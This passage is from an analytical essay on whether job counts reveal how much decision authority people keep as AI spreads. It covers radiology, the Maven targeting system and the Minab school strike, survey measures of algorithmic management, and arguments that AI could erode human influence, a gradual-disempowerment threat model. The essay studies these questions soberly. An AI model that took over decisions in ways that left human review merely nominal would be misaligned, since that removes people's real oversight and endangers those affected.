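In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because software would obviously do better than them within five years. Hospitals hired more radiologists instead. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to more than 400. The Mayo Clinic is only one large and prosperous employer, but demand was strong across the country. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress.

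Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If software had halved the reading time and nothing else had changed, the hospitals would have needed 18% fewer radiologists. A rise of a little over a fifth in the total workload would have offset that.

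Radiologists generally kept authority over diagnosis as well. A typical program marks a suspicious area or moves an urgent scan to the front of the queue, and a radiologist then reads the scan and signs the report. A Swedish breast screening trial, published by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023, showed that software can save work without making the final decision. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial of about 80,000 women, software gave each scan in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest.

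| | Standard reading | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 40,024 | 39,996 |
| Readings by radiologists | 83,231 | 46,345 |
| Cancers found | 203 | 244 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, but a radiologist still looked at every scan, so the share of cases decided by software alone stayed at zero. If hospitals adopted this method and the number of scans didn't grow, they could employ fewer radiologists without letting software decide any case alone. Headcount and human authority could then diverge in the same direction as in share trading.

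Reading every scan doesn't guarantee real authority over the diagnosis. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in an experiment, also published in 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from AI. When the suggested rating was correct, the most experienced radiologists got about 82% of the scans right. When it was wrong, they got about 46% right. The least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%. The radiologists had the scan in front of them and were free to disagree, but a wrong suggestion still swayed many of them. (The experiment used far more wrong suggestions than a good program would make, so it says more about how people treat a suggestion than about how many patients get a wrong diagnosis.)

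In 2022 ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to issue reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports only on X-rays that it classifies with high confidence as showing nothing abnormal, and doctors report on the rest. A hospital that used it could automate a larger share of its reports without employing fewer radiologists.

In radiology, jobs thus grew up to 2025 while doctors mostly kept their formal authority. It is less certain how much real authority they kept. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this record is also weak evidence about who will read scans in a few years.

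### Twenty people in place of 2,000

Military targeting is harder to classify than telephone exchanges or radiology because both the fall in headcount and the loss of authority are disputed. The best-known employment figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, targeting software built by Palantir, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

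Maven collects images and other data from satellites and sensors and highlights possible targets for intelligence analysts to review. It then passes the analysts' choices to the people who decide what to strike, sends approved requests to the units that will fire, and returns images of the damage to the analysts. Without it, people do much of this by hand, including matching each target with a weapon and asking for permission.

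Using Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. The Maven cell was 99% smaller, a reduction about the same as the fall in the number of traders on Goldman Sachs's desk in New York.

The comparison doesn't show that 1,980 people lost their jobs. The 20 were taking part in exercises, which ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the 2,000 were fighting a war. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the system, but didn't publish the performance measure or most details of how the software works. The two counts may also cover different work. At least 21 companies helped build Maven, and their engineers updated it in 90-day cycles. The count of 20 leaves out those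 engineers, much as Goldman's count of two traders leaves out its 200 engineers.

The comparison also does not show that software took over decisions, because the chain of command still had to approve each strike in the exercises. But army leaders hoped that Maven would eventually let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, one commander approving every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each. Dividing them among 20 people would allow 72 seconds per decision, but nobody would have time to check anyone else's.

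### Maven in the Iran war

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale when it and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis. The total passed 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, puts the total at 13,500 US strikes and states that Maven supported almost all of them.

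In a March speech, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that besides finding targets, Maven identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to do it, including the direction of attack and the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports the speech. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, credited AI with reducing work that used to take hours or days to seconds.

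A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate isn't a measure of how long people considered each target, especially on the first day of a war, when most of the targets could have been ready. Many strikes in a war's first hours hit *deliberate targets*, which planners have chosen in advance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a list that Central Command has built up over decades and that military lawyers examine. People would normally check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

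Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the time people had to review the intelligence was "exceedingly small", though he didn't give a figure. He thought having so little time made it harder for them to keep meaningful control over what the military struck.

### The school in Minab

The dispute over who decides has centred on a strike that hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on the first morning of the war. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to reporters, though as of June the government had not officially admitted causing civilian harm.

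All sides agree that the intelligence was out of date. The building had once been part of a military base. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder, which cites the LA Times. People reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database. Senator Kaine's office described the same warning in a letter to the defence secretary and complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

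One explanation is human error. Albergotti, writing less than three weeks after the strike, argued from interviews with former military officials that AI would probably not have made this mistake. The school appeared in public business listings, and newer satellite images showed a separate entrance and new walls. A program that compared old and new images might have detected these changes. An internal US report also attributed the strike to human error and denied that the technology had misidentified the building, according to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog.

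Later reports gave software a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A French account of Bloomberg's reporting, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributes the strike to Palantir's AI in its headline, but its summary lists excessive reliance on Maven as one factor alongside faulty intelligence and old images.

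These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The site could have been on the military's list for years before Maven recommended striking it that morning. In that case, people made the original mistake, and Maven helped turn it into a strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but sped up its use and left fewer chances to verify it.

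It is also unclear how much the language model inside Maven contributed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps other software identify points of interest. Both reports could be true if "suggested" means that Claude chose targets from an existing list.

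### Was the final decision real?

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike the school. He is probably right, since US procedures require a person to approve a strike. But that person's authority was more than formal only if they had a realistic chance of discovering that the building was a school and stopping the attack.

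Albergotti points out that reviewers who saw only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Like the Cigna doctors who had only a diagnosis code to look at, they could have refused approval but had little information on which to base a refusal. If the reviewers did see only the old information, real authority over the target lay largely with whoever maintained the database and with the software that proposed the site for that day.

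A report in July complicates this. Three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform had contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored repeated warnings before the Minab school strike for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, people made at least one important decision themselves, which was to put speed ahead of checking the intelligence again. In that case, they still had authority, though they used it terribly.

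The people who skipped the checks may not have been the ones who approved the strike. A senior officer could have made a rule decision to ignore alerts on hundreds of targets at once. A lower-ranking officer who then approved one of those targets might have had no time to investigate it and no idea that an alert existed. Senior people would have kept real authority, while the person responsible for the individual case had only formal authority.

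Civilian leaders had also changed rules in ways that weakened the review of targets. The Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme to limit civilian harm in 2025 and lowered the level of command needed to authorise lethal force, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm went from 10 people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Here jobs and the capacity to challenge a target fell together because of a political choice. The number of jobs is tiny next to the supposed 1,980, but the people in them were responsible for checking whether civilians were in danger.

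The military's own records could probably settle much of the dispute.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The target's history in the database | Whether people or software first proposed the site, and when |
| Maven's recommendation for 28 February | Whether it ranked the site highly, and from what data |
| The log of alerts | Which warnings appeared, who dismissed them and on whose orders |
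| The approver's activity in the system | How long they had the file open, and the dates of the images they saw |
| Other targets from the same day | How many the reviewers rejected or sent back for checking |

The last record matters because even careful reviewers can make a single mistake. If the reviewers sent back 100 of the first 1,000 targets and missed this one, their approval was a real check that failed. If they sent back none, either the list was almost perfect, which is hard to believe given the school, or most of the reviews were nominal. Planting errors in the list, such as old targets that are now schools or clinics, would further test the reviewers.

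A Pentagon investigation may contain some of this. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes might well have saved the school, but they would also mean that the officer who approves a target relies on software for both the recommendation and the warning that something is wrong with it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lay in whether anyone checked the result afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine made the decision.

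### Where these cases belong

The four-way comparison of headcount and authority looks less one-sided with these cases in it.

| | Headcount | Case decisions | Rule decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone exchanges | Fell | Passed to switches and callers | Stayed with AT&T's managers and engineers |
| Radiology to 2025 | Rose | Stayed mostly with doctors, though software can sway them | Stayed with hospitals, doctors and regulators |
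| Military targeting | Unknown outside exercises | Formally human, but real authority is in dispute | Stayed with commanders and political leaders |

In telephone exchanges, as in Dutch student grants, both jobs and human decisions on individual cases fell. In radiology, jobs grew and people kept their authority, though this classification is somewhat doubtful. Anyone who inferred from employment what had happened to authority over individual cases would have been right in both groups.

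Military targeting can't yet be classified. The evidence for grouping it with share trading, where staff numbers fell while a few people stayed in control, is a headcount from an exercise and an approval that nobody outside the Pentagon has been able to examine.

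## What employment figures can and cannot show about authority

Whether job losses and lost authority are related depends on whether jobs fall more often in sectors where people lost authority than in sectors where they kept it. Exceptions such as share trading can't show that the two are unrelated, just as one heavy smoker who lives to 95 can't show that smoking is harmless.

### How far a job trend should move an estimate

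Suppose that people have lost decision authority in 300 of 1,000 sectors. Someone who knows only this and picks a sector at random should estimate a 30% chance that people there lost authority. Statisticians call this starting estimate the *prior*. She then learns that the sector has lost jobs. The table shows how much her estimate should rise if job losses are weakly linked to lost authority, and how much if they are strongly linked.

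| | Weak link | Strong link |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs fall in this share of sectors that lost authority | 60% (180 of 300) | 80% (240 of 300) |
| Jobs fall in this share of sectors that kept it | 50% (350 of 700) | 20% (140 of 700) |
| Chance that a shrinking sector lost authority | 180 ÷ 530 = 34% | 240 ÷ 380 = 63% |

Dividing the first rate by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is 1.2 for the weak link and 4 for the strong one. A ratio of 1 would mean the job trend was no evidence. A ratio of 1.2 is very weak evidence, raising the estimate only from 30% to 34%.

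These rates are inventions. Nobody has measured the real ones, so nobody knows which column is closer to the truth.

Exceptions can't show whether the link between employment and authority is strong or weak, because there are many in both cases. With the strong link, 60 of 1,000 sectors lost authority without losing jobs and 140 lost jobs without losing authority, for a total of 200 exceptions. With the weak link, there are 470.

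The well-known exceptions could even show that employment is very good evidence about authority, the opposite of what people usually conclude from them. If jobs fell in only 20% of the sectors that lost authority and in 80% of those that kept it, a fall in jobs would lower the estimated chance that a sector had lost authority from 30% to 10%. Job losses would be useless as evidence only if they were about equally common in both groups.

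A random sample of 100 sectors would help a lot. If 30 of them had lost authority, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the strong link's gap of 60 points but not the weak link's gap of 10. The hard part would be finding out what happened to authority in each sector, and at which level of decision.

Headcount is much better evidence of authority when a researcher also knows the number of cases, as with the estimate that Facebook's reviewers could have handled only about 6% of its enforcement decisions. Such a calculation gives a maximum for the share of decisions people made, but no minimum, because a company could hire enough people to look at every case and still have them approve each one in a second.

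### The missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if earlier growth had continued. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US. They extended the 2005–19 trend to the present and got about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off, and that AI may be part of the reason.

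The size of the gap depends on the trend line. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the expected total would be about 1.1 million lower and most of the gap would disappear. The fall of 700,000 since 2023 doesn't depend on the trend line.

The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Either could reduce employment whether or not software was taking over decisions, so the fall in employment is weaker evidence about authority. If the strong link in the table holds and another cause has an even chance of cutting jobs in any sector, jobs fall in 90% of the sectors that lost authority (the original 80% plus half of the remaining 20%) and in 60% of the others. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1.5, and a fall in jobs raises the estimate to 39% instead of 63%.

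Even if AI caused the whole gap, the figure would not show which decisions had moved. Some of the missing jobs seem to be junior ones. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. Junior employees rarely set company policy. If AI now writes the drafts they used to write, and the same managers still read and correct them, little authority has moved. The same number of jobs could be missing if AI instead settles the small cases that juniors used to settle, which would mean people had lost those decisions.

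*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 rather than relying on a single trend line. It uses records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations with high AI use from the rest. After 2023, real wage growth declined by 6.7% in the high-use occupations, but the paper found no detectable effect on employment.

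This doesn't contradict the Burning Glass estimate. High interest rates could slow hiring in both groups of occupations, and a comparison between them would miss that. The data also stop in 2025 and come from one company's product. But the result does suggest that AI can change a job before it changes the number of people doing it. (It would be a stretch to read the slower wage growth as a loss of authority. The effect was largest among the lowest earners, who probably had little authority to lose, and the top earners showed no significant effect.)

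### Who gets counted, and where

Official figures can show employment falling in a sector where it is growing if more of the workers are paid by outside agencies. Temporary workers in a US factory often work beside its own employees, but official statistics count them in the temporary-help industry, as Dey, Houseman and Polivka explain in *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Temporary Help Services*. Their earlier paper, *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Staffing Services* (2012), estimates that staffing agencies added 2.3% to manufacturing employment in 1989 and 9.2% in 2006.

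Those percentages are large enough to reverse a small trend. Imagine a factory that followed the national pattern.

| | 1989 | 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the factory's payroll | 1,000 | 950 | −5% |
| From staffing agencies | 23 | 87 | +278% |
| Everyone working there | 1,023 | 1,037 | +1% |

The official figures would show employment at the factory falling, even though more people worked there. American manufacturing lost far more than 5% of its jobs over this period, so the agencies made a real decline look larger.

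The opposite error is possible at Meta, which plans to use fewer outside firms for moderation and strengthen its own workforce. If Meta hired 1,000 people directly while its contractors lost 5,000, its own headcount would grow even though 4,000 fewer people did the work.

Whether you count jobs at a desk, a firm or across a whole sector matters even more. Goldman's New York share traders almost disappeared, while the city's securities jobs reached a record. A wider count isn't always better, because hiring another thousand financial advisers doesn't change who places share orders. The most useful count would cover everyone who makes the decision in question, at every organisation that might have taken it over.

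That last condition matters because people can lose authority across a sector without any firm changing how it works. Suppose people make 90% of the decisions at one taxi company and 10% at a rival that relies on an app. If the first company has 80% of the customers, people make 74% of the decisions in the city. If customers switch until the rival has 80%, people make only 26%. A researcher who studied each company separately would find no change at either.

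### Surveys of management by software

Survey questions can address authority more directly than employment statistics do, but the answers depend heavily on what is asked. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms used at least one of 15 kinds of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

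These figures are high partly because a firm needed only one tool to be counted. Software that records working hours qualifies, even if nobody uses the data to decide anything. Tools with more serious consequences were less common. Across all six countries, only 14% of firms used software to penalise poor performance.

The best source for workers' own answers is the European Working Conditions Survey, for which the EU agency Eurofound interviewed 36,644 people face to face in 35 countries in 2024. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that 17% of EU workers said a computer program monitored their performance to a large or some extent, 16% said a program allocated their tasks, and 10% said one determined when they worked. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which excludes the self-employed, gives slightly higher figures of 19% for monitoring and 18% for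 task allocation.

*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, gives a figure of 42.3% from the same survey. Its definition must be broader than Eurofound's, because Eurofound's three percentages add up to only 43% and many workers surely reported more than one of the practices. Other surveys give different figures, including one for the European Commission that Euronews (2025) covered.

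| Estimated use | Measured as a share of | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | EU firms | European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks |
| 25% | European workplaces | Visionary Analytics, for the European Commission |
| 79% | Firms in four European countries | OECD |
| 42.3% | EU workers | European Working Conditions Survey, as De Micheli and colleagues use it |
| 51.3% | EU workers | Eurobarometer |

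Some of the differences can be reconciled because large companies use such software more often, so a small share of firms can employ a large share of workers. If 15 firms with 200 employees each use it and 85 firms with 40 employees each don't, 15% of firms have adopted it but 47% of workers are at a firm that has.

None of these percentages measures the share of decisions that are automated. De Micheli and colleagues find that most of the software assists managers and doesn't decide by itself. A supervisor who gets a suggested rota and rewrites half of it has kept most of her authority, but her staff might reasonably say that a program allocates their tasks.

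About 60% of managers in the OECD survey said their decisions had improved with the tools, and managers also reported having more information, speed and autonomy. But 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% couldn't follow the software's logic. Managers can feel autonomous while having little real authority. For example, a manager who approves twice as many decisions in a day may feel more in control, even if she understands fewer of them.

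In Eurofound's survey, about 26% of workers said a program decided some elements of their work, and 15% of all workers said they also had a clear procedure for raising a disagreement. Roughly one worker in nine therefore had automated decisions and no clear way to contest them. The 15% figure measures only formal protection, since it doesn't show how often a complaint changes anything.

There is some evidence that the software reduces workers' discretion. In Hilde Nagell's survey of Norwegian workers, published by the think tank FEPS, algorithmic management was associated with less job autonomy. The survey also found that the harm isn't inevitable and that workplace conditions matter. This association could arise partly because companies introduce the software in jobs that already had little autonomy. Following the same workers before and after its introduction would be a better test.

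### Thirty years of workers' discretion in Britain

Britain has an unusually long record of how much say employees have in their work, because the Skills and Employment Survey has asked about it in much the same way since the early 1990s. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, reports on the 2024 survey, which interviewed 2,824 working adults in their homes. Just under a third of those selected took part. The comparisons over time cover employees aged 20 to 60.

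The survey asks employees how much influence they have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and the quality standards they work to. Employees have "high discretion" if their average answer rounds to "a great deal". By this measure 62% had it in 1992, 44% in 2012 and 34% in 2024. With samples of around 3,000 people, a fall of 10 points since 2012 is far too large to be chance. (The other 66% aren't powerless. Someone who answers "a fair amount" to all four questions falls outside the group.)

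Across the UK workforce as a whole, the number of people working rose by several million between 1992 and 2024, while the average employee's say over their own work shrank. *Are Skill Requirements on the Rise*, which uses the same survey, describes a "historically tight labour market".

The timing also gives little evidence that discretion falls when employment does. Duncan Gallie, writing for the IPA, a British organisation that promotes employee involvement, identifies two periods when discretion declined, from 1992 to 2001 and from 2012 to 2024. Employment grew strongly during most of both. Discretion was stable from 2001 to 2012, despite the financial crisis and a deep recession. Three periods are too few to establish a pattern, but in these years job losses would have been a poor warning sign of falling discretion.

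The growth of skilled work makes the decline more surprising. In 2024, 46% of workers said they would need a graduate-level qualification to get their current job, up from about 20% in 1986. Skilled employees have more discretion, so the shift toward skilled jobs should have raised average discretion.

The survey does not show that software caused the declines in discretion. Few British workplaces in the 1990s had programs that could direct their staff, so closer supervision and stricter targets are more likely explanations for the first decline. Discretion has recently fallen most sharply among associate professionals and people in care and sales. It did not clearly pass to the people above them, because managers and professionals also reported less influence over decisions in their organisations. In 2024, 74% of employees said their employer held meetings where they could express their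 views, but only 28% thought they had much influence over decisions that affected their work.

The European record is more mixed. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* reports that the EU workforce is still growing while workers have become less able to influence work processes and apply their own ideas. Yet Eurofound's index of "skills and discretion" has risen since 2010 because, according to its *Trends in job quality*, the index also covers training and the use of skills, and gains in those outweighed the loss of influence. Employees also gained some control over their hours, even as they lost influence over how they work. The share who could adapt their hours within limits rose from 16% in 2010 to 22% in 2024.

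### Other ways to measure authority

Kulveit and colleagues want to measure human influence more directly, though they admit that many social systems offer no outside standard to measure it against. Their proposal to track the share of major corporate decisions that AI primarily makes comes closest to measuring who decides, but a company might count only the final choice. If an AI system examines 40 possible acquisitions, rejects 38 and presents two to the board, the company could record one major decision made by people, even though no person considered the 38 rejections. Companies would also have to agree on what "primarily" means, and the contradictions in the EU's moderation database show how badly such labels can work.

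Unsupervised spending by AI is easier to define because it leaves a record in the accounts. But the total can be large when little is at stake. A trading program that buys and resells the same $10 million of shares 100 times in a day has spent $1 billion, although it never had more than $10 million at risk. And if an executive signs an AI system's proposal for a $1 billion data centre without reading it, none of that spending counts as unsupervised. Measuring the most that a system can lose or commit before a person has to approve would correct the inflated trading total, but it still wouldn't count the data centre.

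Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. This would help track who or what does the work, but it could mislead about control, because AI's share would rise even if robots packed every parcel in a warehouse exactly as a human supervisor instructed. They also suggest the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand the law, but lobbyists who win enough exemptions can make a law unreadable even if AI plays no part.

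A natural measure of human authority over individual cases is the *override rate*, the share of software recommendations that human reviewers reject. A falling rate is ambiguous, however. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 200 of them bad, and reviewers reject 180 of the bad ones and none of the good ones.

| | At first | The software improves | The reviewers stop paying attention |
|---|---|---|---|
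| Bad recommendations | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Bad recommendations rejected | 180 | 45 | 45 |
| Override rate | 18% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Bad recommendations that take effect | 20 | 5 | 155 |

The override rate falls by the same amount whether or not reviewers stay attentive, but only inattentive reviewers let 155 bad recommendations through. Planting known errors would show which case applies, because attentive reviewers would catch about 90% of them and inattentive ones about 23%.

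*Reversal rates* measure the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, so they depend on who appeals. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims, and appealing is so tedious that only 500 people do it. If 400 of them win, the reversal rate is 80%. If the insurer then makes appeals easy, 5,000 people might appeal and 1,000 might win. The reversal rate would fall to 20%, even though people had corrected two and a half times as many decisions. Dividing reversals by all refusals avoids this problem, since that share would rise from 4% to 10%.

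Employment figures would add little to a good direct measure of authority. If the direct measure had a likelihood ratio of 4, employment had one of 1.2, and the two were independent, their combined ratio would be 4.8. Adding the employment figure would then raise the estimate from 63% to 67%. In practice it would probably add less, because a company that replaces its review department with software changes both measures at once.

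## Job loss as a cause of lost influence

Even if employment is a poor measure of who makes decisions today, job losses could still cause people to lose influence later, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. On this view, influence has narrowed to fewer people at a trading desk with two traders, even if those two are firmly in control.

### Why it helps to be needed

The argument has four premises:

1. Governments and companies treat people fairly well partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
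2. AI could come to do most of people's work more cheaply.
3. Governments and companies that depended less on people would have less reason to serve them.
4. Votes, laws and consumer spending would not make up for this, because they would weaken too.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that powerful organisations care about people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. A government funded by taxes gains from good schools and reliable courts because they make its citizens more productive. Silicon Valley companies gave their engineers free meals and laundry service because the engineers could easily leave for a competitor.

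Depending on other people also limits what the powerful can attempt. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that anyone who wants to stage a coup, invade a country or run Amazon today needs many people to cooperate. Goldman's 600 traders could each have refused an order they thought improper, warned a regulator or taken clients to a rival. The people who remain can do the same, but the bank now needs far fewer people to cooperate.

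The premise that AI will do most of people's work is a forecast. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's. They are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

Votes could lose influence because economic power tends to carry over into politics. Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections, but where biased AI systems run by technology companies help choose the candidates. The candidates compete over who offers the best handouts, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, also expects governments to face pressure to restrict civil liberties. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He argued that people with no economic contribution to make could still become activists,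 but that governments that restricted their civil liberties might then have an advantage over those that didn't.

Losing influence this way would not look like failure at first. In its summary of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, 80,000 Hours gives the example of a financial firm whose AI outcompetes human traders. The firm succeeds, and its competitors copy it. If the argument is right, there should be profitable trading desks with a few people in charge, but the same is true if humans are keeping control. Finding such a desk is therefore little help in deciding between the two views.

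### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine's main evidence that governments neglect people they don't need comes from *rentier states*, which rely largely on income from a natural resource. A government that can sell oil or minerals earns little extra by educating its people. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

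Drago and Laine expect AI to create the same incentives as oil does, which they call the "intelligence curse". Parents may well want a human teacher, but this won't create teaching jobs if nobody has a reason to fund the school. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its army and bureaucracy.

Their own examples show how much the results can vary.

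| | Income from resources | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 30% of state revenue | A national fund worth over $300,000 per person |
| DR Congo | About a third of state revenue | Widespread extreme poverty |
| Oman | Just over $8,000 per person | Deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Just over $8,000 per person | Deaths of young children fell from 263 per 1,000 births to 109 |

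Norway was a stable democracy with a competent bureaucracy before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions.

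Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a fairer comparison. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and for decades afterwards each was ruled by a single autocrat and had similar resource income. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog attribute the countries' different outcomes to fear of revolt, which led some rulers to build welfare states. Drago and Laine reply that such a ruler can always return to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless.

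These cases show that a government which doesn't need its people can neglect them, but not that it will. They also provide little evidence about a country where almost nobody works, because Norwegians still have jobs and most of their government's revenue doesn't come from oil. People can be treated well without having influence. Omani children were far more likely to survive, but their parents still couldn't vote the sultan out.

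(Some retellings lose these differences. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI to prevent the same outcome, names Oman and Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.)

### Why fewer workers can have more leverage

The number of workers in an occupation also doesn't measure how much an employer needs each of them. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) treat a job as a bundle of tasks and assume that anyone who holds it must be able to do every task that machines haven't taken over. The hardest remaining task therefore limits who can do the job. As a result, automating an occupation's expert tasks tends to increase employment and lower pay, while automating its easy tasks tends to reduce employment and raise pay.

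In the US, software took over filing and basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them to resolve the difficult discrepancies. By contrast, scanners and software took over tracking and pricing from inventory clerks and left them mostly counting and stocking shelves.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
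| Inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Multiplying jobs by hourly pay suggests that employers' total hourly wage bill for accounting clerks fell only about 5%, even though the number of clerks fell by almost a third. Each remaining clerk was probably harder to replace and so better able to bargain. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, but each became easier to replace.

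To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and matched them with pay and employment in 303 occupations. They counted a task as expert if its description used rare, specialised words. When the required expertise changed, pay and employment tended to move in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. (They admit another possible reason for the loss of accounting jobs, which is that each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer.)

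The direction can also change over time within one occupation. Autor and Thompson suggest that Amazon's inventory software first removed most of the thinking from warehouse work. If robots now take over the simple physical tasks, the remaining jobs could be fewer, more technical and better paid. Each remaining worker might then have more leverage even as warehouse employment fell, though the people who lost their jobs would have none.

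This weakens the objection for one occupation, but not for the whole economy. Scarce expertise is valuable only while machines can't supply it. Autor and Thompson accept that most people would have nothing to sell if AI could do every task better and more cheaply.

### Moving to other work

One reply to the objection is that people who lose their jobs in one industry can find work in another, so governments and employers still need them. About 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that didn't exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* adds that new kinds of work create demand for scarce skills, which employers pay extra for. Building factories during the Second World War, for instance, seems to have helped local workers move into better-paid, more skilled jobs.

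This reply is convincing for share trading. Employment in New York's securities industry reached a record after Goldman's traders had gone, and the government needed taxpayers as much as ever. But new jobs often go to different people, as many of AT&T's telephone operators found.

The reply also depends on people doing the new work. The Strategist's *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI* points out that employers have little reason to hire people for new tasks if AI is better at those too. So past automation is reassuring only if there remain enough valuable tasks that people do better or more cheaply than AI.

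### Influence without a job

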